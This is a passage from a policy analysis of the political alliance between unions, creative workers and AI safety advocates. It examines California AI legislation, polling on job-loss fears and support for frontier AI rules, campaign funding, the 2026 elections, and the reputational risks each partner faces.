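Few of the demands conflict, so a legislature with enough time could meet both sets, and California's seems to have had enough. In 2025 it passed both SB 53 and the earlier bill on automated firing. In 2026 state senator Jerry McNerney carried bills for both causes. His office's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026) lists SB 813, on independent assessment of AI safety risks, among the bills that became law. He also wrote SB 947, which the AFL-CIO's California federation sponsored. It passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, and went to Governor Newsom. CalMatters'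 *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union as a supporter of SB 53, alongside groups that fear AI could go rogue. SB 53 also gave labor 3 of the 14 seats on a body that plans a public computing cluster.

Distant risks and present harms may compete more for political credit than for time. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed the bill on automated firing. A governor who has signed a light law on catastrophic risk can claim to have acted on AI, which makes it easier to refuse a bill that employers dislike more. This is the most plausible form of the complaint, but a law on present harms can also make it easier to refuse a bill on catastrophic risk. In 2024 some of the artists who supported SB 1047 suspected Newsom of using the performers' bills for that purpose. Employers' opposition alone could also explain the 2025 veto.

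National governments provide mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued a few months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk were about extreme dangers, and the fourth was about democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said other international bodies were already handling present harms. The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though its committee did not rule out catastrophe. Nobody appears to have counted hearings or staff hours, which would measure legislators' attention more directly than a list of laws.

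### Money and organizers

No data appear to track grants or staff moving from one cause to the other. The few figures available do not suggest a collapse in funding for work on present harms. In August 2023, five months after the DAIR statement, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years. Its 2021 grant had been $1 million over three years, so the yearly amount rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, received $1.33 million over three years that month, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

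These grants don't settle whether talk of extinction diverts money from present harms, because foundations plan grants months ahead and the recipients might have received more without that talk. Distraction would cost unions or artists money only if the same donors were choosing between the causes. Many of the largest safety donors give because they fear a catastrophe and might never have paid for a campaign against workplace surveillance. Competition is more likely over Encode's funding. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, but also the Archewell Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which could have supported other technology campaigns. But there is no evidence that any of them cut another group's grant to pay for Encode's.

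Some money, however, has gone to outreach to unions and creatives through the Future of Life Institute. Labor has also continued its own organizing. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy says that a California coalition of more than 40 labor, civil rights, consumer and other groups has made a lot of progress. Her organization, TechEquity, leads the coalition.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were also signing up online influencers to warn about AI's dangers. An influencer's video about extinction might replace one about a present harm, such as deepfakes, or one unrelated to AI.

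### When present harms crowd out frontier rules

Safety advocates, conversely, have reason to worry that present harms would dominate a joint campaign. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that their movement raised the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about what moves people, such a coalition would advertise mostly about jobs and mental health. Its supporters would then expect laws on those issues, and its lobbyists would have little public pressure behind a limit on frontier training. The AFL-CIO's principles contain no such limit, so a campaign that adopted them as its common program would leave out what safety advocates want most.

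This has not happened to Encode, which lists only ten people on its staff page. It helped pass the deepfake law and still won frontier laws in three states while working with unions against preemption. The Illinois law even requires outside audits of frontier developers. But these were separate bills, so no one had to decide which demand to give up. If a single bill combined job protections with frontier rules, sponsors who were short of votes would have to make that choice. SB 53 came closest to such a test. Its sponsors conceded something from each side to industry opponents, giving up the audits that safety groups wanted and whistleblower protection for contract workers.

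## Whether fear of job loss becomes support for frontier safety rules

A joint campaign that talked mostly about jobs could still help safety advocates if people who fear for their jobs went on to support limits on frontier AI. For that to happen, people would have to expect AI to destroy jobs, want the government to regulate AI somehow, favor frontier safety rules in particular, and vote or act on that view. Pollsters have found majorities for each of the first three, but those majorities may only partly overlap. Acting on the view also requires more sacrifice than agreeing with a pollster, since a union member might have to desert her usual party over frontier rules.

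### Fear for the country's jobs and for one's own

Americans worry much more about jobs than about extinction. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Roughly half or more of the people who saw a high risk to jobs therefore did not see a high risk of extinction.

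Fewer people expect to lose their own jobs to AI than expect it to cause job losses in general. In May 2026, a quarter of Americans told YouGov (2026) they were very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depend on, and another quarter were somewhat worried. A year earlier, the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights asked registered voters about their own jobs only, and 14 percent were very worried and 24 percent somewhat worried, according to Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). The same month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Americans expected AI to cause job losses but that workers did not expect to lose their own jobs. The 2025 figures may now be too low, since Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes worry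 about job loss as rising.

### From worry to some kind of regulation

In the ABC poll, two-thirds of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. That is twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction, so at least half of the people who wanted more regulation must have had other worries.

Fear of job loss is probably one reason people want the government to restrict AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September poll, concern about jobs was "especially pronounced" among people who wanted the government to restrict AI rather than promote it. YouGov found that 74 percent of people who were very worried about their family's jobs were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects, compared with 35 percent of those who were not worried at all. But a general distrust of technology companies could produce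 both the worry and the pessimism, and people who are pessimistic about AI may not want any particular law.

Polls also give conflicting results on how concern about AI's speed varies with age. Adults under 30 were the most worried about jobs in YouGov's poll, yet 64 percent thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79 percent of people aged 65 and over. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found younger people more concerned about speed than older people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

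David Byler, head of research at Noble Predictive Insights, has a simpler explanation for why support for regulation is more common than fear of losing one's own job. Most people don't work in AI, he says, so "you don't lose anything by regulating AI". If he is right, support is broad because most people don't expect regulation to hurt them, and it could shrink once opponents persuade voters that a rule would raise prices or help China.

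People who expect job losses may also doubt that the government would regulate AI well. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which two-thirds of respondents thought government policy would not ensure appropriate use of AI. These respondents were especially likely to think AI would eliminate jobs. A worker with both views might welcome a frontier safety rule but see little point in campaigning for it.

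### Two majorities without a link

The AP-NORC poll appears to show public support for the alliance. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Two groups of 80 percent must overlap by at least 60 percent, so at least about 60 percent of adults said both.

That overlap doesn't show that one concern leads to the other. If the two answers were unrelated, 64 percent of people (80 percent of 80 percent) would still give both. The invented example below shows why the size of each majority isn't enough to show a link. In both cases, 60 of 100 people fear job loss and 70 support a frontier rule.

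| Invented group of 100 people | Support the rule | Do not support it | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link: fear job loss | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| No link: do not fear it | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Link: fear job loss | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Link: do not fear it | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Poll totals alone would show the same two majorities in both cases. A union that made more people afraid for their jobs might gain support for the rule, but only if the fear and the support are linked and the fear causes the support.

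To tell the cases apart, a pollster has to report support for a specific frontier rule separately for people who fear for their jobs and people who don't. Results for union households would also help, because union leaders answer to those voters. CBS's September finding comes closest, but it concerns restrictions on AI in general, and the CBS article gives no percentages for the two groups.

### Support for frontier rules in particular

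Pollsters most often ask whether AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent of respondents thought so in February 2026. YouGov found 71 percent in May, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in October. These results don't establish a trend, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure. They also don't show what people want to slow. For example, a truck driver who told the Associated Press that AI worried him was thinking of self-driving trucks on Interstate 35, which a frontier safety law would not take off the road.

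The word "regulation" is just as vague. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 76 percent of respondents said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants. An employer could follow that rule while its software supplier trained a far more dangerous model.

Advocates have paid for polls with more specific questions. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025, after giving them descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. According to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop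 it.

The same survey allows a rough comparison of the unions' fear with the safety advocates'. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 61 percent called mass unemployment a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 64 percent said the same of systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways. Among people who knew more about what AI can already do, 67 percent accepted the unemployment reason and 72 percent the one about harmful goals, compared with 53 and 56 percent among people who knew least. The two concerns seem to rise together, though better-informed people may just be more willing to accept any serious argument about AI.

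Most respondents (83 percent) also considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. At least 64 percent supported each of three policies that no government could adopt at once: an immediate pause, testing like that for medicines, and rules like those for software. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52 percent supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have endorsed both. People who agree this readily with the statements they are shown are not a dependable majority for any one policy.

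The institute's next poll tested the principles of its Pro-Human AI Declaration. Tavern Research, the pollster that Nguyen names, questioned 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, 2026. They read six pairs of opposing statements, and between 69 and 80 percent chose the institute's side in each pair. The most popular statement, at 80 percent, began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and also covered human control, monopolies, children, privacy and liability. Someone worried only about a layoff could pick it for its opening words. A voter who wanted moderate regulation could hardly choose the alternative, which offered fast progress, few rules and narrow liability.

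Respondents then rated the principles one at a time. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 85 percent agreed humans should be able to override AI systems, while 69 percent agreed with the declaration's conditional prohibition of superintelligence and 9 percent disagreed. But the institute's *AI Principles* (2026) shows weaker conviction about the prohibition than about other questions of human control. 45 percent strongly agreed with the prohibition, while 69 percent strongly agreed that there should be a way to shut powerful systems down. Another 24 percent were not sure about the prohibition. The question did not define "superintelligence", and it came after six pairs of statements that had set out the institute's case.

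Polls that make people choose between policies are more informative, since respondents cannot agree with everything. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they were offered. The institute favors such standards and chose which alternatives to offer.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Paid for by advocates | Closest result to support for a frontier rule |
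|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute and Bryson Gillette | Sept. 29–Oct. 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults | Yes | 64% say no superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever |
| Pew Research Center | Feb. 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 adults | No | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly |
| Future of Life Institute and Tavern Research | Feb. 19–20, 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Yes | 69% would prohibit superintelligence for now |
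| The Economist and YouGov | May 9–11, 2026 | 1,549 adult citizens | No | 71% say AI is moving too fast |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Yes | 86% want an off switch for the most powerful systems |
| CBS News and YouGov | Sept. 16–18, 2026 | 2,051 adults | No | Most want to slow AI; very few want to stop it |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | U.S. adults | No | About 80% call human control of AI highly important |
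| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | Oct. 9–13, 2026 | 2,545 adults | No | Two-thirds say the government regulates AI too little |

The independent polls make it plausible that most Americans would accept frontier rules, but they may not put them first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay for a think tank, says that voters, when asked to choose, tend to worry more about economic disruption than about loss of human control. People who want caution also disagree about who should enforce it. In a 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent the states and 24 percent Congress.

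### Experiments on automation and policy

An experiment can show whether fear causes support, because researchers randomly choose who reads an alarming message. Experiments on automation have produced some results that are encouraging for the alliance and some that are discouraging.

In a study published in 2020, the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik gave Americans versions of a story about a factory closing that blamed new technology, weak demand, bad management or foreign outsourcing, then asked how the government should respond. Reading about the layoffs increased support for government action, mostly for restricting imports, and the stories about outsourcing increased support for import restrictions the most. Only the story about bad management increased support for payments to the workers. The choices did not include limiting the technology, so the study doesn't show whether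 reading about layoffs would increase support for that.

*No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) reports three experiments in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. The workers came to see automation as a greater threat, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. A union could therefore alarm its members about automation without increasing their support for any policy.

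A 2022 study of Spanish workers by Aina Gallego, Alexander Kuo and colleagues is more encouraging for safety advocates. People who worried about technology at work were more likely to support policies to slow technological change, but not more likely to support compensation for those who lost out. Policies that slow technology are closer to frontier safety rules than retraining is. Still, a worker who wants her employer to install robots more slowly may have no opinion on how an AI lab trains its next model.

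All three studies appeared before ChatGPT, and none tested a message about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi did test such messages, but they measured worry rather than support for laws. Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages, but their results also don't show what newly concerned people would want done. A better test would show one group a message about layoffs, another a message about losing control of AI, and a third no message. Everyone would then choose among advance notice of layoffs, retraining, a tax on AI, import limits and a limit on frontier training. If the layoff message moved people mostly toward retraining, a jobs campaign would mostly be building support for retraining rather than for frontier rules.

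### What lawmakers propose for AI layoffs

Members of Congress who want to respond to fear of layoffs have mostly written bills about layoffs. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes four:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Response to job loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (2025) | Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley | Large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs |
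| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (2026) | Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs | A tax on AI use, which rises with unemployment, pays for new jobs |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (2026) | Senator Mark Kelly | Taxes on AI use, digital advertising and excess profits can pay for retraining |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (2026) | Senator Ron Wyden | Longer unemployment benefits in bad times, plus retraining |

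Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks, double the usual maximum, if the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent. Kelly's would take half of the AI industry's excess profits. Neither would require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. The taxes on AI use might slow adoption by making AI more expensive, and a tax on profits would leave companies with less money for training. But as CBS describes the bills, none limits what companies may train.

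Casar has addressed job loss and frontier safety through separate proposals. He introduced the tax on AI use in August, and he and Bernie Sanders announced a ban on superintelligence in September. He evidently cares about both problems, but a colleague who hears only from worried workers can support the tax and ignore the ban. The data center moratorium is a rare bill that combines job protection with safety review.

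This is weak evidence about voters, because legislators also consider donors, party leaders and what can pass. But it does show that politicians of both parties have found ways to respond to fear of job loss without regulating frontier AI.

### The 2026 elections

In his December 2 speech, Sanders said that voters in 46 out of 47 communities had put a moratorium on new data centers or limited their construction, according to the Hindustan Times. The numbers are right, but they refer to ballot measures, not communities. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) attributes them to Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections. By November 4, Ballotpedia had counted 47 decided measures on 2026 ballots, and 46 of the results favored tighter limits. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives 40 out of 41 for November 3 alone. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota,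 where voters rejected extra review for certain large industrial projects.

Not all the winning measures stopped construction. Some apply only to data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. Others require officials to get public approval first, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The strictest measures, in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centers outright and won 76 and 77 percent of the vote.

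These votes are better evidence of commitment than any poll, because people turned out and the results have legal force. Voters also resisted technology companies and their allies, who outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

But the voters had reasons of their own, which did not come from unions or safety advocates. The measures dealt mainly with electricity demand, the size of the buildings and residents' say over them. An organizer in northern Florida said that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door, according to the same article, which the news site Capital B first published. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a Politico poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as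 their biggest concern, 24 percent blackouts and 21 percent job loss. Support for a nearby data center fell from 37 to 23 percent if it would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill. A developer that paid for its own power plant might win back many of these people, and could then use the data center to train a larger model.

General views of AI did play some part in how people voted. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data center in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. The opponents could include people who feared layoffs, deepfakes or extinction, but the ballot did not record their reasons.

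NBC's exit poll found that 56 percent of voters in the congressional races called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The question asked about both together, and a voter could name many major factors. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that most of the roughly 80,000 people in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. About 4 in 10 wanted their vote to express opposition to Trump. CBS News (2026) likewise described the election as a referendum on him, driven partly by economic frustration. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after making data centers central to his campaign, but Democrats gained with many kinds of voters that year.

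Republican voters provide the clearest test of whether opposition to AI projects changes votes. In the CBS exit poll, most of them opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. If a nearby data center with a visible effect on power bills did not move them to another party, a rule about training frontier models is unlikely to do so on its own.

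## Reputational costs of the alliance for each side

Each partner in an alliance can lose support it already has. Safety advocates may look partisan or opposed to technology, and AI companies and moderate legislators may stop talking to them. The advocates may also have to defend claims they know are weak. Unions and creative workers may appear to depend on money from the technology industry or to believe predictions that many of their members doubt.

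### The charge of hating technology

People who might accept that superintelligence is dangerous could stop listening if the warning comes from a movement that seems to dislike everything about AI. Dean Ball made this argument in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional the day after Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote that the actors who had joined the campaign knew little about catastrophic risk and liked anything that "hurts AI". He considered most safety advocates optimists about technology and feared they would form an "unholy alliance" with unions and become "just another generic left-wing cause".

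He was right about some of the actors, such as Adam Conover, who mocked the idea of a robot uprising. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, had much the same impression of SAG-AFTRA's letter. But he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he saw more specific concern about extinction in the artists' open letter. He also described Joseph Gordon-Levitt as a long-time effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many safety advocates. Gordon-Levitt is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI board members who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023, so he presumably had reasons to worry about AI besides Hollywood jobs.

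The association can also put off safety advocates. In February 2026 the campaign group PauseAI organized a British protest with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, came away thinking that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that he had lent support to a general campaign against big technology companies, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

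Alexander replied to Ball that coalition partners don't have to agree on everything. He also doubted that moderation would be rewarded, because safety advocates had already weakened SB 1047 and its opponents still said it would ruin California. Later events partly support both men. Ball had suggested splitting the bill into smaller ones on audits, whistleblowers or transparency. A year later SB 53 became law, keeping the whistleblower and transparency provisions but dropping the audits. But the Service Employees International Union supported SB 53 as well, so safety advocates got their smaller bill without losing a union ally.

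### Identification with one party

Once voters associate a policy with one party, supporters of the other have a reason to reject it without examining it. American unions bring this risk to an alliance. In *Building Our Power to Create a Better Future*, Weingarten (2026) told the teachers' union that Republican officeholders' support for its priorities had averaged 8 percent since Trump's first term, compared with 95 percent for Democrats. She wanted the union to help win majorities in 2026 and the White House in 2028, which gives Republican legislators little reason to help her coalition.

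David Sacks, whom Trump appointed as AI and crypto czar, has already linked safety advocates with the left. In January 2026, he called the "doomer" outlook a "self-inflicted injury" for the United States and complained of overregulation, including Bernie Sanders's call for a data center moratorium, according to Fortune (2026).

Safety advocates can answer that they have Republican allies too. Alexander valued Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 because nobody could call Musk a nanny-state Democrat. Senator Josh Hawley said Sanders's moratorium was getting at "the real concern people have". The Jerusalem Post reported that Sanders told an interviewer many people on the right shared his concerns about AI. In October the Guardrails Alliance, which unions help to fund, set out to oppose both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against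 AI-backed candidates*).

Safety groups have also worked against the left in Democratic primaries. In North Carolina, a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Foushee narrowly won in March, and by August she was sponsoring a tax on AI use with Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the superintelligence ban, so the split between the two camps did not last long.

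All this makes it hard to call the coalition a branch of the Democratic Party. A majority of Republican voters want more regulation of AI, but this evidence doesn't show what they think when they see a teachers' union among the signatories.

### Access to companies and legislators

Safety researchers rely on AI companies for early access to models, and a company may give less access to people who campaign alongside its critics. Moderate legislators might also avoid a group whose allies threaten to withhold election help, as Lorena Gonzalez did with Newsom. Ball's appeal for compromise implies that such costs exist, but he named no company or legislator that had excluded anyone.

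Anthropic, at least, did not break with safety advocates over their union allies. In February 2026, well after unions and actors had campaigned for SB 1047, it pledged $20 million to Public First, a super PAC that safety advocates had started, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). In September, six months after the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in independent evaluators, though they might still refuse access to campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute.

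The industry's money gives legislators a more obvious reason for caution. Leading the Future, the super PAC that favors light rules, promised to spend at least $10 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier safety law. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores said that its founders wanted to "make an example" of him and that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million for or against him, and he lost the June primary (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept). Keeping his distance from unions would probably not have helped him, because Leading the Future had singled him out over a frontier law.

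The threat looked smaller by autumn. Bot Mutiny reported that, according to an analysis by The Intercept, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the third quarter.

### Answering for an ally's claims

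A reporter who finds that one of a coalition's claims is false may doubt the rest. At a September 2025 hearing on a proposed data center in Howell Township, Michigan, nearly two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Understanding AI points out that data centers use little water compared with factories or farms, and that some safety advocates know the problem is exaggerated. Advocates who correct the exaggeration in public embarrass people they want as allies, but those who keep quiet may share the blame for it.

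The water claim comes mostly from local activists, but unions also have stories that need checking, such as Liz Shuler's account of the sick worker who died after an AI system instructed them to keep working. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* says instead that the worker had back pain and that an algorithm denied them a reassignment. Both versions could be parts of one story, but back pain is not an obvious cause of death, so a safety advocate should find out what happened before repeating the account.

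Safety advocates' allies may also want the wrong law. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, written during artists' protests against AI images in December 2022, warns advocates not to support artists' policies merely because they are "better than nothing". A badly aimed rule could be hard to replace later.

Commenters replied that hardly anyone had proposed adopting the artists' whole program, and that most artists wanted consent and payment rather than a ban on training. The author answered that the post urged care and did not reject collaboration. The post also says that if very powerful AI is less than five years away, backing poorly designed rules from "vaguely friendly groups" would be "desperate, but sensible". Those five years run out at the end of 2027, when some safety advocates expect such systems.

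The simplest protection is to endorse only a particular text. The Project Liberty Institute did this when it signed the declaration with a note about the parts that needed work.

### What opponents attack

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 mostly attacked the donors behind it and its premise. When someone listed the effective altruist (EA) groups that supported the bill, Garry Tan of Y Combinator replied "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* blamed "Doomer billionaires" who paid salaries at one of the bill's sponsors. *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, objected to restricting California's leading industry over a "theoretical scenario".

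These attacks don't concern unions or actors, but they date from July and August, before most of the unions and actors had endorsed the bill. Ball did attack the link at the end of September. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* treats safety advocates and Hollywood unions as separate factions and compares the unions to longshoremen who oppose automated ports.

Later attacks were similar. In November 2025 Sacks blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). A spokesman for Leading the Future warned of "extreme ideological gatekeepers". When Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence ban, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued that it would delay medical breakthroughs and help China. ITIF didn't mention labor, but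 no union had endorsed the bill, so there was no union link for it to criticize.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng comes closest to attacking the coalition itself. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organizations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He says these organizations have moved from extinction to warfare, the environment, jobs and children. This criticism hardly applies to unions, which worried about jobs long before ChatGPT, but it is a bigger problem for a safety group that advertises about jobs because that message polled well.

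Attacking organized labor would also offend some unions that AI companies need. In March 2026, Altman and the building trades' federation issued a joint statement in which he praised union construction workers for "laying the foundation for the AI economy". Fortune (2026) also reports that a Pennsylvania boilermakers' local, which had recruited no apprentices for four years, was assembling a class of more than 200.

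Voters may rarely hear any of this. Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration, some of which would not mention AI. The accusation that safety advocates hate technology is aimed mostly at people who already follow AI policy.

### Risks to unions and creators

Union leaders denounce AI "oligarchs", as Axios reported, but some of their allies get money from technology fortunes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded several of the groups that supported SB 1047. Anthropic's pledge to Public First is more awkward because the company builds frontier models. A union member could reasonably ask whether the rules her leaders endorse would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

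Many labor activists also think AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and work, told Understanding AI that many in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation or surveillance. He said Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". If a union repeats an AI executive's warning that his product could end the world, these activists may think the union is advertising the product for him.

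SB 1047 weakened that suspicion. Alexander thinks socialists began to take safety advocates more seriously after seeing them fight Google, Meta and OpenAI. The socialist magazine Jacobin described the dispute as "capitalism versus humanity", though the article's author, Garrison Lovely, is an effective altruist. Nathan Robinson, editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, is a better example of a socialist whose views shifted. He had dismissed most claims about AI as hype but changed his mind after using it.

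Creators risk allying with people who don't much mind if creators lose their incomes. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* expresses sympathy for artists but says it is "not worth sacrificing a technologically richer world" to protect their earnings, and predicts that most readers of the forum LessWrong will agree. An illustrator who read that passage would have good reason to wonder whether her allies would still support artists after winning the law they want on frontier AI.

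Some unions have direct ties to AI companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later the union's president, Randi Weingarten, still listed the academy as part of its plan for AI, along with a "tech tax" and limits on AI for young children. The union still signed a declaration that would prohibit what two of the donors are trying to build. But it could lose the funding, and critics can easily ask whether the money influences its positions.

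The AFL-CIO partnered with Microsoft in December 2023 to share information about AI with labor leaders, bring workers' views to developers and work on policy. It is unclear whether the partnership is still active. The federation's language about AI has since become much harsher. Its president, Liz Shuler, has called unregulated AI the biggest threat to working people "of our lifetime".

### Experiments on radical allies

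In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a movement's radicals help or hurt its moderates. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants first read about a group whose tactics and goals varied, then all read the same description of a moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either marched peacefully, or it blocked traffic, threw blood on meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence.

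The radical tactics made people like the radicals less and the moderates more, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. In both experiments, support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. A radical goal, such as ending all human use of animals, had no clear effect on support for the moderates.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but in an American one with 455 people, the radicals lost support instead. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Green parties lost votes near places where activists had committed sabotage. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. A moderate group could therefore look better beside the movement's radicals while the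 whole movement becomes less popular.

These results carry over poorly to the alliance because its partners differ more in their goals than in their tactics. A ban on superintelligence is a radical demand, but signing a declaration or going on strike is a milder tactic than throwing blood on trucks. The moderates in the experiments also were not formally tied to the radicals, whereas a joint signature encourages people to see the partners as one group. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents may deliberately link moderates to radicals, which could cancel the benefit. None of these experiments tested an unpopular ally from another movement, and nobody appears to have run one about AI.

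The findings on tactics matter more if someone turns violent. After an attack on Altman's property in 2026, Transformer reported that PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" all violence. Figures associated with Leading the Future blamed inflammatory talk about AI. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the industry watchdog Tyler Johnston have since connected Leading the Future's sister organization to an account called "John Doomer", which posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack. If they are right, a group allied with the industry was connected to the kind of extremism that others then blamed on safety advocates.

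### Whether disclaimers help

Leaders on every side of the alliance deny that they oppose technology. "What we are is anti-greed," Shuler said in April. Sanders told the Senate that he was no Luddite, and the Creators Coalition on AI says that it does not reject AI altogether. No one appears to have tested whether such statements change minds. They fit public opinion, since most Americans want to slow AI and very few want to stop it, but they can only help if listeners believe them.

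Sanders's denial is the hardest to believe because he also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. ITIF objects that more capable systems would do more for medicine. Sanders can answer only by arguing that existing or specialized AI is good enough, or that the danger outweighs the lost benefits. Praising AI's medical uses, as he did in the Senate, makes neither argument. To support their own denials, the Creators Coalition can point to members who already use AI in their work, and Shuler can point to the partnership with Microsoft, if it survives.

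The teachers' union has the most convincing evidence that it isn't hostile to technology, because it trains its members to use AI. But AI companies pay for the training, which makes it harder for Weingarten to show that the union is independent of them.
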